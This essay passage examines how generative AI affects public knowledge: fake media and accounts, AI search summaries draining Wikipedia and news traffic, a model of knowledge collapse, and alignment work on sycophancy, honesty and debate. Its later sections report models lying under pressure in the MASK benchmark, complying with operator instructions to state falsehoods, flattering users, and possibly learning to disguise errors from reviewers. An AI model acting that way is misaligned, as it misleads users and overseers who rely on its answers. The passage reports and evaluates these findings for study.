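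This seems to be the effect of generated media that adds most to the harm of social media. People could always lie about a document or a quotation, but for most of the past century they had to explain away a clear film of an event. Witnesses can still confirm that an image is real, and the accusation against the Harris photograph failed because many independent witnesses did so. A recording made by one person in a private room has no such support, and such recordings are often the ones that expose wrongdoing.

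### Was it ever hard to make fakes?

Sceptics argue that the fear of fakes misjudges what limits misinformation. Anyone could write a false story before 2022 without special software, but the hard part is finding an audience willing to give it attention and believe it. If attention is the limit, making falsehoods easier to produce changes little.

Simon and Altay set out most of the evidence for this. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertising in the 2024 US presidential election, yet professional persuasion on that scale achieves very little. A pooled analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. When researchers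 removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, neither political knowledge nor candidates' popularity changed measurably.

The midterm figures fit this argument better than they appeared to in the headlines. Videos were already affordable to make, and AI made them cheaper still, so most of the $187 million must have been spent on getting people to see them.

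*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* also predicts that AI will change little overall, but it makes an exception for groups with few resources, which had struggled to produce content. A video generator adds little for a party that already has a film crew, but a lot for a fraudster or a small propaganda office. The paper also predicts large effects where a state controls AI development and can build its own narratives into the models.

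The sceptics have stronger evidence about votes than about factual beliefs. Simon and Altay themselves note that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but barely affect how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. Factual beliefs can therefore change without changing votes, so a study that finds no effect on votes doesn't show that a false claim convinced nobody. Simon and Altay also describe a study in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. In such a case, the average belief might hardly change even though the two groups' beliefs diverge.

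Cheap production can also help to win attention. If one video in 10,000 goes viral, someone who makes ten has a 0.1% chance of a hit, while someone who makes 10,000 has a 63% chance, because $1 - 0.9999^{10000} \approx 0.63$. This works less well once everybody does it, because the videos compete for the same viewers.

Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warned before the midterms that "we've only seen the tip of the iceberg" (quoted in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns*, 2025). Politicians did become more comfortable with the technology, as she predicted, but as far as anyone can yet tell, the sceptics were right that this would not produce a spectacular deception.

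### Invented people and false majorities

The argument about attention depends on the assumption that a fake has to find an audience and persuade it. Fake accounts can avoid both steps. They can reply to posts that already have an audience, and their number alone can affect readers.

Suppose a post has 100 comments from real people and a share $p$ of them support some claim. If an operator adds $b$ comments that all support it, supporters appear to be in the majority once

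$$b > 100\,(1 - 2p)$$

If 30 of 100 real comments on a post support a view, 41 fake comments are enough to make that view look like the majority. The number needed depends on how many people comment, not on how many read. If 100,000 people see the post and read the whole thread, 41 accounts have given all of them a false picture of opinion.

Fabricated accounts can matter even if readers don't change their own minds. People take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and they speak more freely when they think others agree with them. Dan Williams's explanation of social media relies on the same process among real people, but an operator with AI could produce the effect for a view that hardly anyone holds.

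The experiment with chatbots that played agreeable political opponents showed that artificial conversation partners can change people's estimates of public opinion. The effect mostly faded, but a network of fake accounts could keep renewing it.

Documented networks are smaller than the theory would allow. In 2024 researchers at Clemson University traced 686 accounts on X that used language models to post more than 130,000 times, mostly in support of Republican candidates. They called the posts "digital yard signs". The comparison fits because a yard sign shows neighbours how much support a candidate has without making an argument. Counting the posts does little to show whether they changed anyone's idea of what most people think.

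Iranian operatives similarly used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated stories, which they offered to small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped the operation, but Darren Linvill, a Clemson researcher whom Ahmed quotes, said legitimate outlets had already published some of the copy. Through these outlets, the operatives reached an audience they would have struggled to attract themselves. A reader who found the same claim under two bylines would also have taken it for two independent reports.

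Paid commenters and fake reporters existed long before language models, and governments could always hire more of them. AI makes fake accounts cheaper to run and harder to detect. Older networks could often be identified because they posted the same text from many accounts, but a model can give each account its own history and opinions and have it reply to other users. Whether fake accounts will commonly make it look as if most people hold a view when they don't depends largely on how well platforms can verify that an account belongs to a person.

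A false impression of majority opinion is also harder to correct than one created by a fake photograph. Someone who learns that a photograph is fake can stop believing it, but finding out that some commenters were fake doesn't show them what most people think. They could learn that from an opinion poll of a random sample, which an assistant with web access could find if they thought to ask.

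## Whether people keep producing the knowledge that models draw on

An assistant can report the results of an opinion poll only if someone has paid for the poll. Most of the other information it provides also comes from people's work, such as a reporter attending a trial, a volunteer writing an encyclopedia article, or a programmer posting the fix for an obscure bug. If people who get answers from assistants stop visiting, funding or adding to such sources, assistants could reduce the supply of material that makes their answers accurate.

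Wikipedia depends on its readers for donations and new editors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs it, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that about 1.5 billion people read it each month. Roughly one in 200 of them donates, and one in 5,500 edits. Henner (2026), a former chair of the foundation's board, explains in the essay *Wikipedia at 25* that visits matter even to a site without advertisements because visitors see the appeals for donations, new editors are often readers who noticed a mistake, and volunteers like to see that people read their work. Someone who gets Wikipedia's facts from an assistant contributes in none of these ways. Still, if Wikipedia lost a tenth of its readers, it would probably lose less than a tenth of its editors, because the people who stop visiting are likely to be the ones who only wanted a quick fact.

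### Clicks with and without AI summaries

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that Google showed an AI summary for 18% of searches by the 900 American adults in Pew's March 2025 browsing study. These adults clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. When there was a summary, they clicked on a source it cited in only 1% of visits. Google tends to show summaries for longer queries and for questions, which might lead to fewer clicks anyway. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these traits, but they could not rule out that other differences between the searches explained it.

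A randomised experiment removes most of that doubt. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension in January 2026. For two weeks, it hid Google's AI summaries from some of them and left the page unchanged for others. On searches that triggered a summary, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when they could see it, a fall of 38%. On other searches the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* summarises a later version of the study, in which the fall was 39.8%.

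Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches in this experiment. If people would otherwise click equally often on searches with and without summaries, a 38% cut in clicks on searches with summaries removes about 16% of all clicks to outside websites.

In the experiment, participants who saw summaries did not search more than those who saw none, although Google maintains that its summaries may increase searching overall and lead people to helpful pages. Those who clicked through did not stay longer on the sites they visited, and people who saw summaries were no more satisfied with their searches. Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people learned something true, so the experiment gives clearer evidence of publishers' losses than of any benefit to users.

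### Which losses AI caused

Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, and Henner give the following figures for Wikipedia and its sister projects:

| Measure | Change | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human page views | down 8% | 2025 | Tarkowski and Valdelli |
| Human page views | down 11.7% | January to May 2026 | Tarkowski and Valdelli |
| Share of human traffic from search engines | 48% to 36% | 2022 to 2025 | Tarkowski and Valdelli |
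| New accounts per month | 317,000 to 202,000 | 2016 to 2025 | Henner |
| Number of edits | up 37% | 2016 to 2025 | Henner |

Human page views on Wikipedia fell to 12.4 billion in May 2026, the lowest monthly figure since current records began in 2015. Automated programs, including those that collect text for AI companies, make up 35% of Wikipedia's traffic and 65% of the traffic that costs most to serve.

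AI cannot explain all of the decline, because new registrations have been dropping by about 5% a year since 2016 and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Henner suspects that younger people would rather scroll through fragments than read articles, and says AI sped up the decline but did not start it. Google had also been showing Wikipedia's facts directly in its results since 2012, so people had less reason to click through to Wikipedia long before Google generated summaries.

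*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how much Google's AI summaries reduced visits to Wikipedia. Google introduced the summaries for all American users in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025. The researchers compared search-engine visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the German versions, then did the same with French. By the end of 2024, English traffic had fallen 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. They estimate the loss at around 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger than 5%.

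Even so, 100 million visits is only about a tenth of what Wikipedia has lost. According to outside estimates in DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, visits fell from more than 165 million a day in March 2022 to fewer than 128 million in March 2025, or by about 1.1 billion a month. AI's share of the loss has probably grown since 2024, because Google seems to show summaries more often. The 100 million estimate also leaves out people who ask a chatbot instead of searching, since they would reduce traffic in every language.

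People may keep editing Wikipedia even if they read it less. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a study which found that, after ChatGPT's launch, readership fell most for Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's output. The study found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less. Henner thinks Wikipedia has never been better, but worries that it depends on a shrinking group of experienced editors.

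The evidence that AI has reduced contributions is stronger for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Studies found that people asked fewer questions and participated less after ChatGPT launched. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) concludes that programmers were getting the same help from AI instead. A programmer who solves a problem with a chatbot leaves no public answer for other people to read or for future models to learn from.

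By contrast, communities on Reddit, a network of discussion forums, gained comments and commenters after exposure to Google's AI summaries, according to another study that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite. They suggest that this is because the summaries cite and link to Reddit unusually often, following a data-sharing agreement between the two companies. Whether a source loses contributors may therefore depend on how prominently the summaries link to it.

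News publishers have lost a lot of search traffic, but nobody has clearly measured how much of the loss AI caused. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that *Business Insider*'s search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. Google showed AI summaries by default only in the last of those three years. Vox Media, which began selling parts of its business in May 2026, blamed the "decimation of search traffic", but a struggling company may leave out other causes.

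A publisher can also use AI answers to guide readers to its own work. In autumn 2024, *The Washington Post* ran an experiment with 37,561 readers who used its search function. Some were randomly chosen to see an AI answer, citing up to five *Post* articles, above the usual results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased the amount of information they consumed in common. This is encouraging for shared factual knowledge, but all the articles came from a newspaper that had already paid to produce them.

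### How good advice could erode common knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of what might happen if AI advice is excellent but people learn less because of it. The model includes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as which drugs treat which diseases. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms. A good decision requires both, since a doctor who notices every symptom but knows no medicine can't choose a treatment.

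People gain both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A doctor who reads up on a puzzling case helps that patient and also learns something that could help other doctors. But the doctor's reward comes from treating the patient, and one doctor's contribution to medicine is too small to affect the decision to read up. Economists call such a benefit to others an externality.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is higher when estimates vary less around the truth. Let $X$ be the precision of general knowledge, which everyone shares, and $Y$ the precision of one person's context-specific knowledge. In slightly simplified notation,

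$$Y = Y_0 + a\,e + \tau$$

where $Y_0$ is what the person starts with, $e$ is their effort, $a$ is how much effort teaches them, and $\tau$ is the precision of the AI's advice. The person chooses the effort that maximises

$$b\,G(X) + c\,G(X)\,G(Y) - \text{cost of effort}$$

Here $G$ is the chance that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to be useful, and $b$ and $c$ are the values of general knowledge alone and of combining it with context-specific knowledge. Effort pays off only through the term in which $G(X)$ multiplies $G(Y)$, so learning about one's own situation is worth less when general knowledge is poor. The next generation inherits general knowledge according to

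$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + k\,N\,e} + d$$

where $N$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, $k$ is how much each unit of effort adds to the pool, and $d$ is how far the world changes between generations. New diseases and new drugs make old knowledge less useful, so $X$ shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

Now suppose that AI advice improves. People already know their own situation well, so extra effort gains them little and they make less of it. The next generation inherits less general knowledge, which lowers the reward for effort again. Some invented numbers, with $b$ set to zero, show how everyone can gain at first and lose later:

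| Stage | General knowledge good enough | Context-specific knowledge good enough | Good decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| AI advice arrives | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Some generations later | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| After collapse | 0% | 90% | 0% |

The people who first receive the advice make better decisions with less work, but the loss of general knowledge harms those who come after them. None of the first recipients could prevent that loss by working harder alone.

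### When knowledge collapses

How far this process goes depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward falls. Suppose a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by $\varepsilon$%. When general knowledge is scarce, $G(X)$ is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so the effort people choose is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. The effort needed to keep $X$ from falling is proportional to $X^2$. The critical value of $\varepsilon$ is therefore 4, above which the effort people choose shrinks faster than the effort needed as $X$ falls.

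Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 6 and the stock of knowledge, $X$, halves. People then make an eighth of their previous effort, but keeping $X$ steady takes a quarter, so a low stock of knowledge shrinks to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, effort only halves, which is more than enough to keep $X$ steady when it is low, so knowledge recovers.

When $\varepsilon$ is above 4, the outcome also depends on how accurate the AI's advice is. Up to some threshold of accuracy, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep a high level of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Beyond that threshold, every society eventually loses it all. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore sharply reduce general knowledge in the long run. When $\varepsilon$ is below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but gradually.

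This is why people can be best off with advice of intermediate accuracy. Once advice is good, improving it adds little to decisions, while losing general knowledge does more harm the scarcer that knowledge becomes. In the model, when collapse is possible and very many people pool their knowledge, the best precision is at least 80% of the level that triggers collapse, which leaves uncomfortably little room for error. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could improve long-run welfare by deliberately making very accurate advice less precise. But the regulator would have to withhold useful advice from people now, based on a threshold that nobody has measured. Wider pooling of what people learn always raises welfare in the model.

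### Assumptions a critic would question

In the basic model, AI advises people on their own situation but provides no general knowledge. Actual assistants also explain subjects such as drugs, tax law and history, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider an AI that helps people pool general knowledge as well. They find that general knowledge still vanishes as advice becomes extremely accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for people's reduced effort.

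General knowledge is also only a by-product in the model, whereas real societies pay scientists, teachers and reporters to produce it. When Acemoglu and colleagues weaken the link between private effort and public knowledge, collapse becomes harder to reach. For example, if doubling one's effort raised one's contribution to common knowledge by only about 40%, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 8 for collapse to occur. But the lost clicks threaten the income that pays some of these professionals.

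An $\varepsilon$ above 4 is a very strong response, and the paper doesn't estimate the real figure. Many people can't reduce their effort that freely. Medical schools, for instance, require years of study no matter how good AI advice becomes.

Finally, the model assumes that all general knowledge goes out of date. Arithmetic and human anatomy hardly change, and libraries will keep what people already know about them. The model fits software, news and new drugs much better, since sources on these subjects soon become misleading if nobody updates them. Even there, it describes a way knowledge could decline but gives no date or probability for a collapse.

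### Cognitive offloading

The model requires only that people make less effort, but relying on AI could also leave them less able to think for themselves. Handing over part of a task can lead people to stop thinking about it, though it can also free them to think about the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with ChatGPT's help remembered their own arguments less well and produced more similar texts. They also cite evidence that AI helped customer service agents by giving them relevant background information.

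Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, makes a philosophical version of the argument. People can accept a claim because it came from a reliable source or because they understand the reasons for it. Hila argues that only understanding produces new knowledge, and that accurate assistants discourage it because people have less reason to check a source that is usually right.

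Nobody can master every subject. The danger is that too few people in each field will understand it well enough to notice a mistake. A hospital, for example, needs some pharmacists who understand antibiotics, even if its patients don't.

### Generated text as a source

People also publish what models tell them, and other models then learn from it or find it in a search. The neuroscientist Almira Osmanović Thunström showed how this can happen by inventing a disease called bixonimania and describing it in a fake preprint (a paper posted online before journal review). The preprint listed authors at a "Department of Advanced Human Trickery" and described research aboard the USS Enterprise, the *Star Trek* spaceship. Its first paragraph stated that the disease did not exist, according to SEE Check, a network of fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe.

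Chatbots began to describe bixonimania as a real illness, and then researchers cited it in a genuine medical paper. Osmanović Thunström thinks the researchers probably asked an AI system for rare conditions, received a believable reference and never read it. Their paper then gave people and models a source in which real authors vouched for the disease. Other papers could have cited that one, and the same error repeated across them would have looked like independent confirmation.

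A made-up disease is an easy case for false information, because no true information about the disease exists to contradict it. One false paper about diabetes would have to compete with thousands of real ones. This error was also easier to discover than most, because the disease's inventor knew it was fake and was looking for the error. If a chatbot invented a disease by accident, nobody would know at first that it was fake.

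Models could also lose true information by learning from generated text. Suppose one in 1,000 documents mentions a rare fact, and a model trained on those documents writes 1,000 new ones, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of the new documents contains the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%. A later model trained only on the new documents could not then learn the fact. Repeating the process removes more and more rare facts, while common ones survive.

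Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which models got worse when developers repeatedly trained them on generated text, and other work in which rewritten or generated text usefully supplemented human writing. The damage depends on whether new human text keeps arriving and whether anyone checks the generated text. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, cites an estimate that people had used AI to help write up to 22% of computer science papers by September 2024. Many of those researchers may have used it only to improve the English in reports of their own results.

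### AI that produces and checks knowledge

All these worries are less serious if AI can replace the knowledge that people stop producing. Jedlička argues that AI is already a significant participant in scientific discovery. AI systems now prove theorems, discover algorithms and predict the structures of proteins. Some divide a research project among several agents that propose hypotheses and criticise each other's work. Others direct robots that run laboratory experiments.

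When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate new knowledge in their model, general knowledge no longer collapses completely. It can still settle at a low level, and more accurate personal advice still lowers it. They expect AI to contribute most where a computer can check the result, as in formal mathematics, because AI can then generate many attempts and keep only the correct ones.

Much of what a society needs to know has no such check. Someone must find out whether a minister took a bribe or whether a town's water makes people ill. An AI system can search public records and analyse samples, but it cannot report what a frightened official would say only to a trusted journalist. Assistants also reject false stories more reliably once a human fact-checker has addressed them.

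AI might therefore expand knowledge of mathematics and chemistry while local reporting declines. A town deciding whether to replace its pipes would lose more from that decline than it gained from the new knowledge.

### What social media did to contributors

Social media also took attention from publishers. Tarkowski and Valdelli point out that platforms designed their feeds to keep people from leaving, and displayed Wikipedia's content without reliably sending readers back to it. Wikipedia got brief bursts of visitors from feeds when something went viral, but never a steady flow of readers or editors.

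A social media feed is empty unless people post, so platforms had a strong reason to keep users contributing. Most posts add little to anyone's knowledge, and some are false. But when a witness posts a video of a flood or a nurse describes a shortage of medicine, reporters can follow up and other people can dispute what was posted.

People can get answers from an assistant without publishing anything. If someone corrects its account of a local election, the correction normally stays in a private conversation. The assistant's developer may use that conversation to train a later model, but other people cannot read, add to or challenge the correction.

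AI companies could replace some of the lost income by paying for what they use. Wikimedia already sells companies faster and better-organised access to its content, which remains free for anyone to copy. Such payments could keep servers running and reporters employed, but they would not by themselves recruit volunteers, who often start editing after noticing an error in an article they were reading.

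## What alignment research can and cannot do about it

Several of these harms come from how developers train their models, though payments to publishers are a matter for contracts and law. When a model flatters a vaccine sceptic, guesses at a drug dose or writes a false press release on request, it is doing what its training rewarded, and different training can change that. Developers made measurable progress on such problems in 2025 and 2026. They have had less success with questions whose answers nobody can check. Better behaviour in each conversation also doesn't guarantee a better-informed public.

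### Training against flattery

After OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, it trained the next generation to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company graded answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal, so the model in effect lost points for the agreement that human raters slightly favour. On a fixed set of test messages, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

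GPT-4o was an easy model to improve on, and OpenAI did the grading itself. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues also doubt that such fixes remove the cause. In most conversations nobody knows the right answer, so training still has to reward what people find helpful. A grader may also miss the subtler kinds of flattery. An assistant can flatter a user without offering praise by picking out only the true facts the user will like, as in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues.

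Anthropic tests a new model for sycophancy by using other models to probe it in thousands of staged conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the model was less sycophantic overall than its predecessors. Anthropic counts excessive contrition as sycophancy, along with excessive praise and agreement. Including contrition is useful because an assistant that apologises when a user objects may also withdraw a correct answer.

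### Telling a lie from a mistake

A model can give a false answer because it has the facts wrong, or because someone has pressed it to say something false. Most tests of truthfulness count both as errors, so a model that knows more appears more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two causes.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers first give the model a reason to misstate the fact. It might have to write a press statement for a client who needs a lower figure. Other examples, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists by type, ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or stand by a falsehood it has already told. The researchers then ask about the fact neutrally, three times, and treat a consistent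 answer as the model's belief. (They don't claim that models believe things as people do.) Comparing the answers with each other and with the truth gives four cases:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 9% | 9% | No | Yes |
| 9% | 11.4% | No | No |

In the last case the model states the true figure, but only by contradicting its own belief.

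Ten leading models of early 2025 lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty depends on how developers design and fine-tune a model, and doesn't come automatically with capability. They also made models somewhat more honest by altering their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while composing an answer.

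Later results support the view that developers can train for honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 tests, reports an honesty rate of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview on this benchmark, the same as for two Claude models from late 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate on the original test was about 73%. But the gains can reverse. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When instructions from the company deploying it called for false claims, it more often wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning described the claims as false but harmless.

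The models are weak at resisting the company that runs the product, and users normally can't see that company's instructions. This is a concern even though some people will see little wrong with the behavior, since a novelist may want a character who believes in alien builders. The benchmark also misses a good deal, since it doesn't count dodging the question or misleading by omission as lying.

### Saying "I don't know"

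An honest model also has to convey how sure it is. Anthropic uses a test called AA-Omniscience, in which a model answers questions on 41 topics without searching the web. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and "I don't know" scores zero. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57, slightly below the earlier Mythos 5. The newer model declined to answer less often, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

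The average score does not show how often a model is wrong, which matters most for false beliefs. A model that gets 60% right and 3% wrong scores 0.57, and so does one that gets 78% right and 21% wrong. The second would give its users seven times as many false answers.

The scoring also affects when a guess is worthwhile. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right and a wrong answer costs $c$ points, guessing earns on average

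$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

which is positive when $p > c/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$, a model trained to score well would answer whenever it was more than 50% sure. That may be fine for a pub quiz. For a drug dose, a developer might set $c$ at 9, so that the model answers only when it is more than 90% sure. No single penalty suits both, and a test that recognises only answers and refusals gives no credit for the most useful reply, which is often "probably, but check".

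Marchal and colleagues want developers to reward models for describing their own uncertainty accurately. They note that current models are often overconfident and confuse established facts with inference, opinion and speculation. A user who hears all of these in the same tone can't tell which claims to check.

### Written rules on truth and political balance

AI companies now publish documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's, the Model Spec, has a section called "Seek the truth together". Under the document's chain of command, OpenAI's instructions outrank those of developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions outrank users'. But most of the rules are defaults, which OpenAI says developers and users can override within set limits.

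*On OpenAI's Model Spec* reports that an early version of the Spec listed "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its defaults. The last is reasonable in a conversation about abortion but harder to follow when someone thinks vaccines cause autism, because correcting that belief means trying to change their mind.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. They used 596 short conversations covering 225 of its clauses, and had GPT-5 Thinking rate each reply from 1 to 7, counting 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI had revised the Model Spec after training the older models, so some improvement was likely. The overall scores also combine honesty with unrelated matters, such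 as whether a model asked for one haiku writes three. Nobody tried to trick the models in these everyday conversations, so the results show little about how they would respond to a determined partisan.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested political balance with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side of a legitimate dispute, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than earlier ones. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, with liberal ones producing more than conservative ones.

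OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show any political bias. That percentage is low partly because most answers are about subjects like recipes, code and homework. If 4% of answers are political, roughly the share of political conversations that Zu found, 0.01% of the total would be one political answer in 400. This is still low, but the test excluded web search, so it didn't cover how ChatGPT chooses its sources. The *AI Pandering* audit found the clearest political tailoring in recommendations of outlets and books.

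*OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press critique, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and mostly measures how the model behaves towards users. That is a fair description, though stopping a model from amplifying a user's slant is useful in itself. The larger gap for shared factual knowledge is that none of the five faults OpenAI measures is factual error, so an assistant could avoid them all and still be wrong. The rule about covering both sides also applies only where several views are legitimate. Someone must first decide whether a question is legitimately disputed or a settled fact, and much political argument is about that decision.

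In its equivalent, Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to be truthful, to express no more or less confidence than the evidence warrants, and never to create a false impression, even through selective emphasis. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic also asks it to be wary of promoting its own views and to help users reason for themselves, to avoid excessive dependence and a narrowing of opinion among the public. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic checks how closely its models follow the constitution on 15 dimensions, including honesty. Those tests examine a model's conduct in conversations, so they can't show whether opinion across a country has narrowed.

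### Answers that nobody can check

All this training depends on being able to recognise a good answer. In mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest, a computer can often check the answer, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. No program can check an answer about whether a paper on trade policy is sound or what a country should do about an ageing population, and it may take decades to find out whether the answer was right.

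People can judge the answers themselves, but then training can correct only the mistakes they notice. Imagine that a model gets 80 of 100 hard questions right. Of its 20 wrong answers, 15 have visible flaws and 5 look convincing. If training removes the 15 visibly flawed answers, accuracy rises to 94% (80 of 85), but reviewers will now find no errors and may trust the model completely. Training might instead teach the model to make its wrong answers look convincing, in which case all 100 answers would pass review and 20 would still be wrong.

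In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a related danger it calls "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful reasoning tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. The essay predicts that AI will soon do much of the work of building such tools. Anyone with enough computing power could then quickly make an impressive one, but it would be hard to know whether its conclusions were accurate. Using a second AI system to judge the tool would raise the same problem with the judge, whose subtle errors could compound.

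The essay describes conceptual research as the worst case, because a clarification may feel satisfying without clarifying anything. It connects this to the computer engineer Wei Dai's writing on metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works and how to tell whether it is making progress. For example, people might have to rely on arguments whose quality they can't assess to decide whether AI systems are conscious.

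Forecasting can test a model's judgement on some difficult subjects. A model that predicts next year's inflation can build a public record. Researchers could also train a model only on text from before a certain date, then ask it about later events whose outcomes they already know. Such tests would cover wars, elections and economic policy better than a benchmark of settled facts does. Forecasting doesn't help with questions about what caused a past recession, since no future event will reveal the answer.

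### Debate and context notes

Alignment researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. One proposal is to have two models argue for opposite answers while a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one. Debaters could show verified quotations from the story, which gave the judges evidence they could trust.

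Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind got more mixed results the same year. Debate helped a weaker model acting as judge when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. When they all had the same information and the questions were hard because of the reasoning involved, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. So debate seems promising for disputes over what a court ruling or a table of crime figures contains. There is less evidence that it helps with disputes over causes, which can't be settled by quoting a source.

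AI can also help people produce corrections that opponents will accept. On X, a Community Note appears only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Soham De and colleagues (2024) found that no note was ever shown on 91% of posts that had at least one proposed. They had a language model combine the proposals for a post into many candidate notes. A second model, trained on millions of past ratings, then chose the one most likely to win support from both sides. For 100 sample posts, participants preferred the resulting note to the best human one 75% of the time.

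The participants rated the notes' helpfulness, quality and clarity, so the ratings don't show whether the notes were accurate. But the method keeps the best feature of Community Notes, which is that everyone who sees the post sees the same correction. Forethought imagines extending such notes to everything people read online, with tools that trace a claim to its origin and highlight manipulative language. Nobody has tried that at scale, and people would have to want it, but those who read the news mainly to support their own side may switch such a tool off.

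### What users want and what the public needs

Assistants could do exactly what their developers and users intend and still leave the public badly informed, because each user's wishes concern only that user.

Marchal and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. An assistant that simply followed the user's interest would explain the theory's logic and its leading supporters at length, and might make it more respectable. An assistant that tried to protect public knowledge would keep interrupting, and the user might find it pedantic and leave. They suggest a fixed minimum, such as refusing to incite violence or endanger public health. Above that, the assistant would add context by default and let the user switch it off. This seems sensible for one curious person, but it doesn't settle what should happen if ten million people switch it off.

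The same conflict exists within a single person. A student may want a finished essay tonight and also want to understand history. An assistant could ask what the student thinks of the structure before offering to write anything, but users who only want the essay can go to a competitor.

Individual alignment could even make division permanent, an outcome sometimes called epistemic lock-in. This could happen in a country where every assistant faithfully serves its users and none tries to seize power or deceive its owner. Conservatives might use an assistant that shares their outlook, and progressives another that shares theirs. A third might be more accurate than either and have a published record to prove it. But people would hear about that record through the assistant they already trust, which has learned that they dislike having their views challenged and would explain why the record is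 less impressive than it looks.

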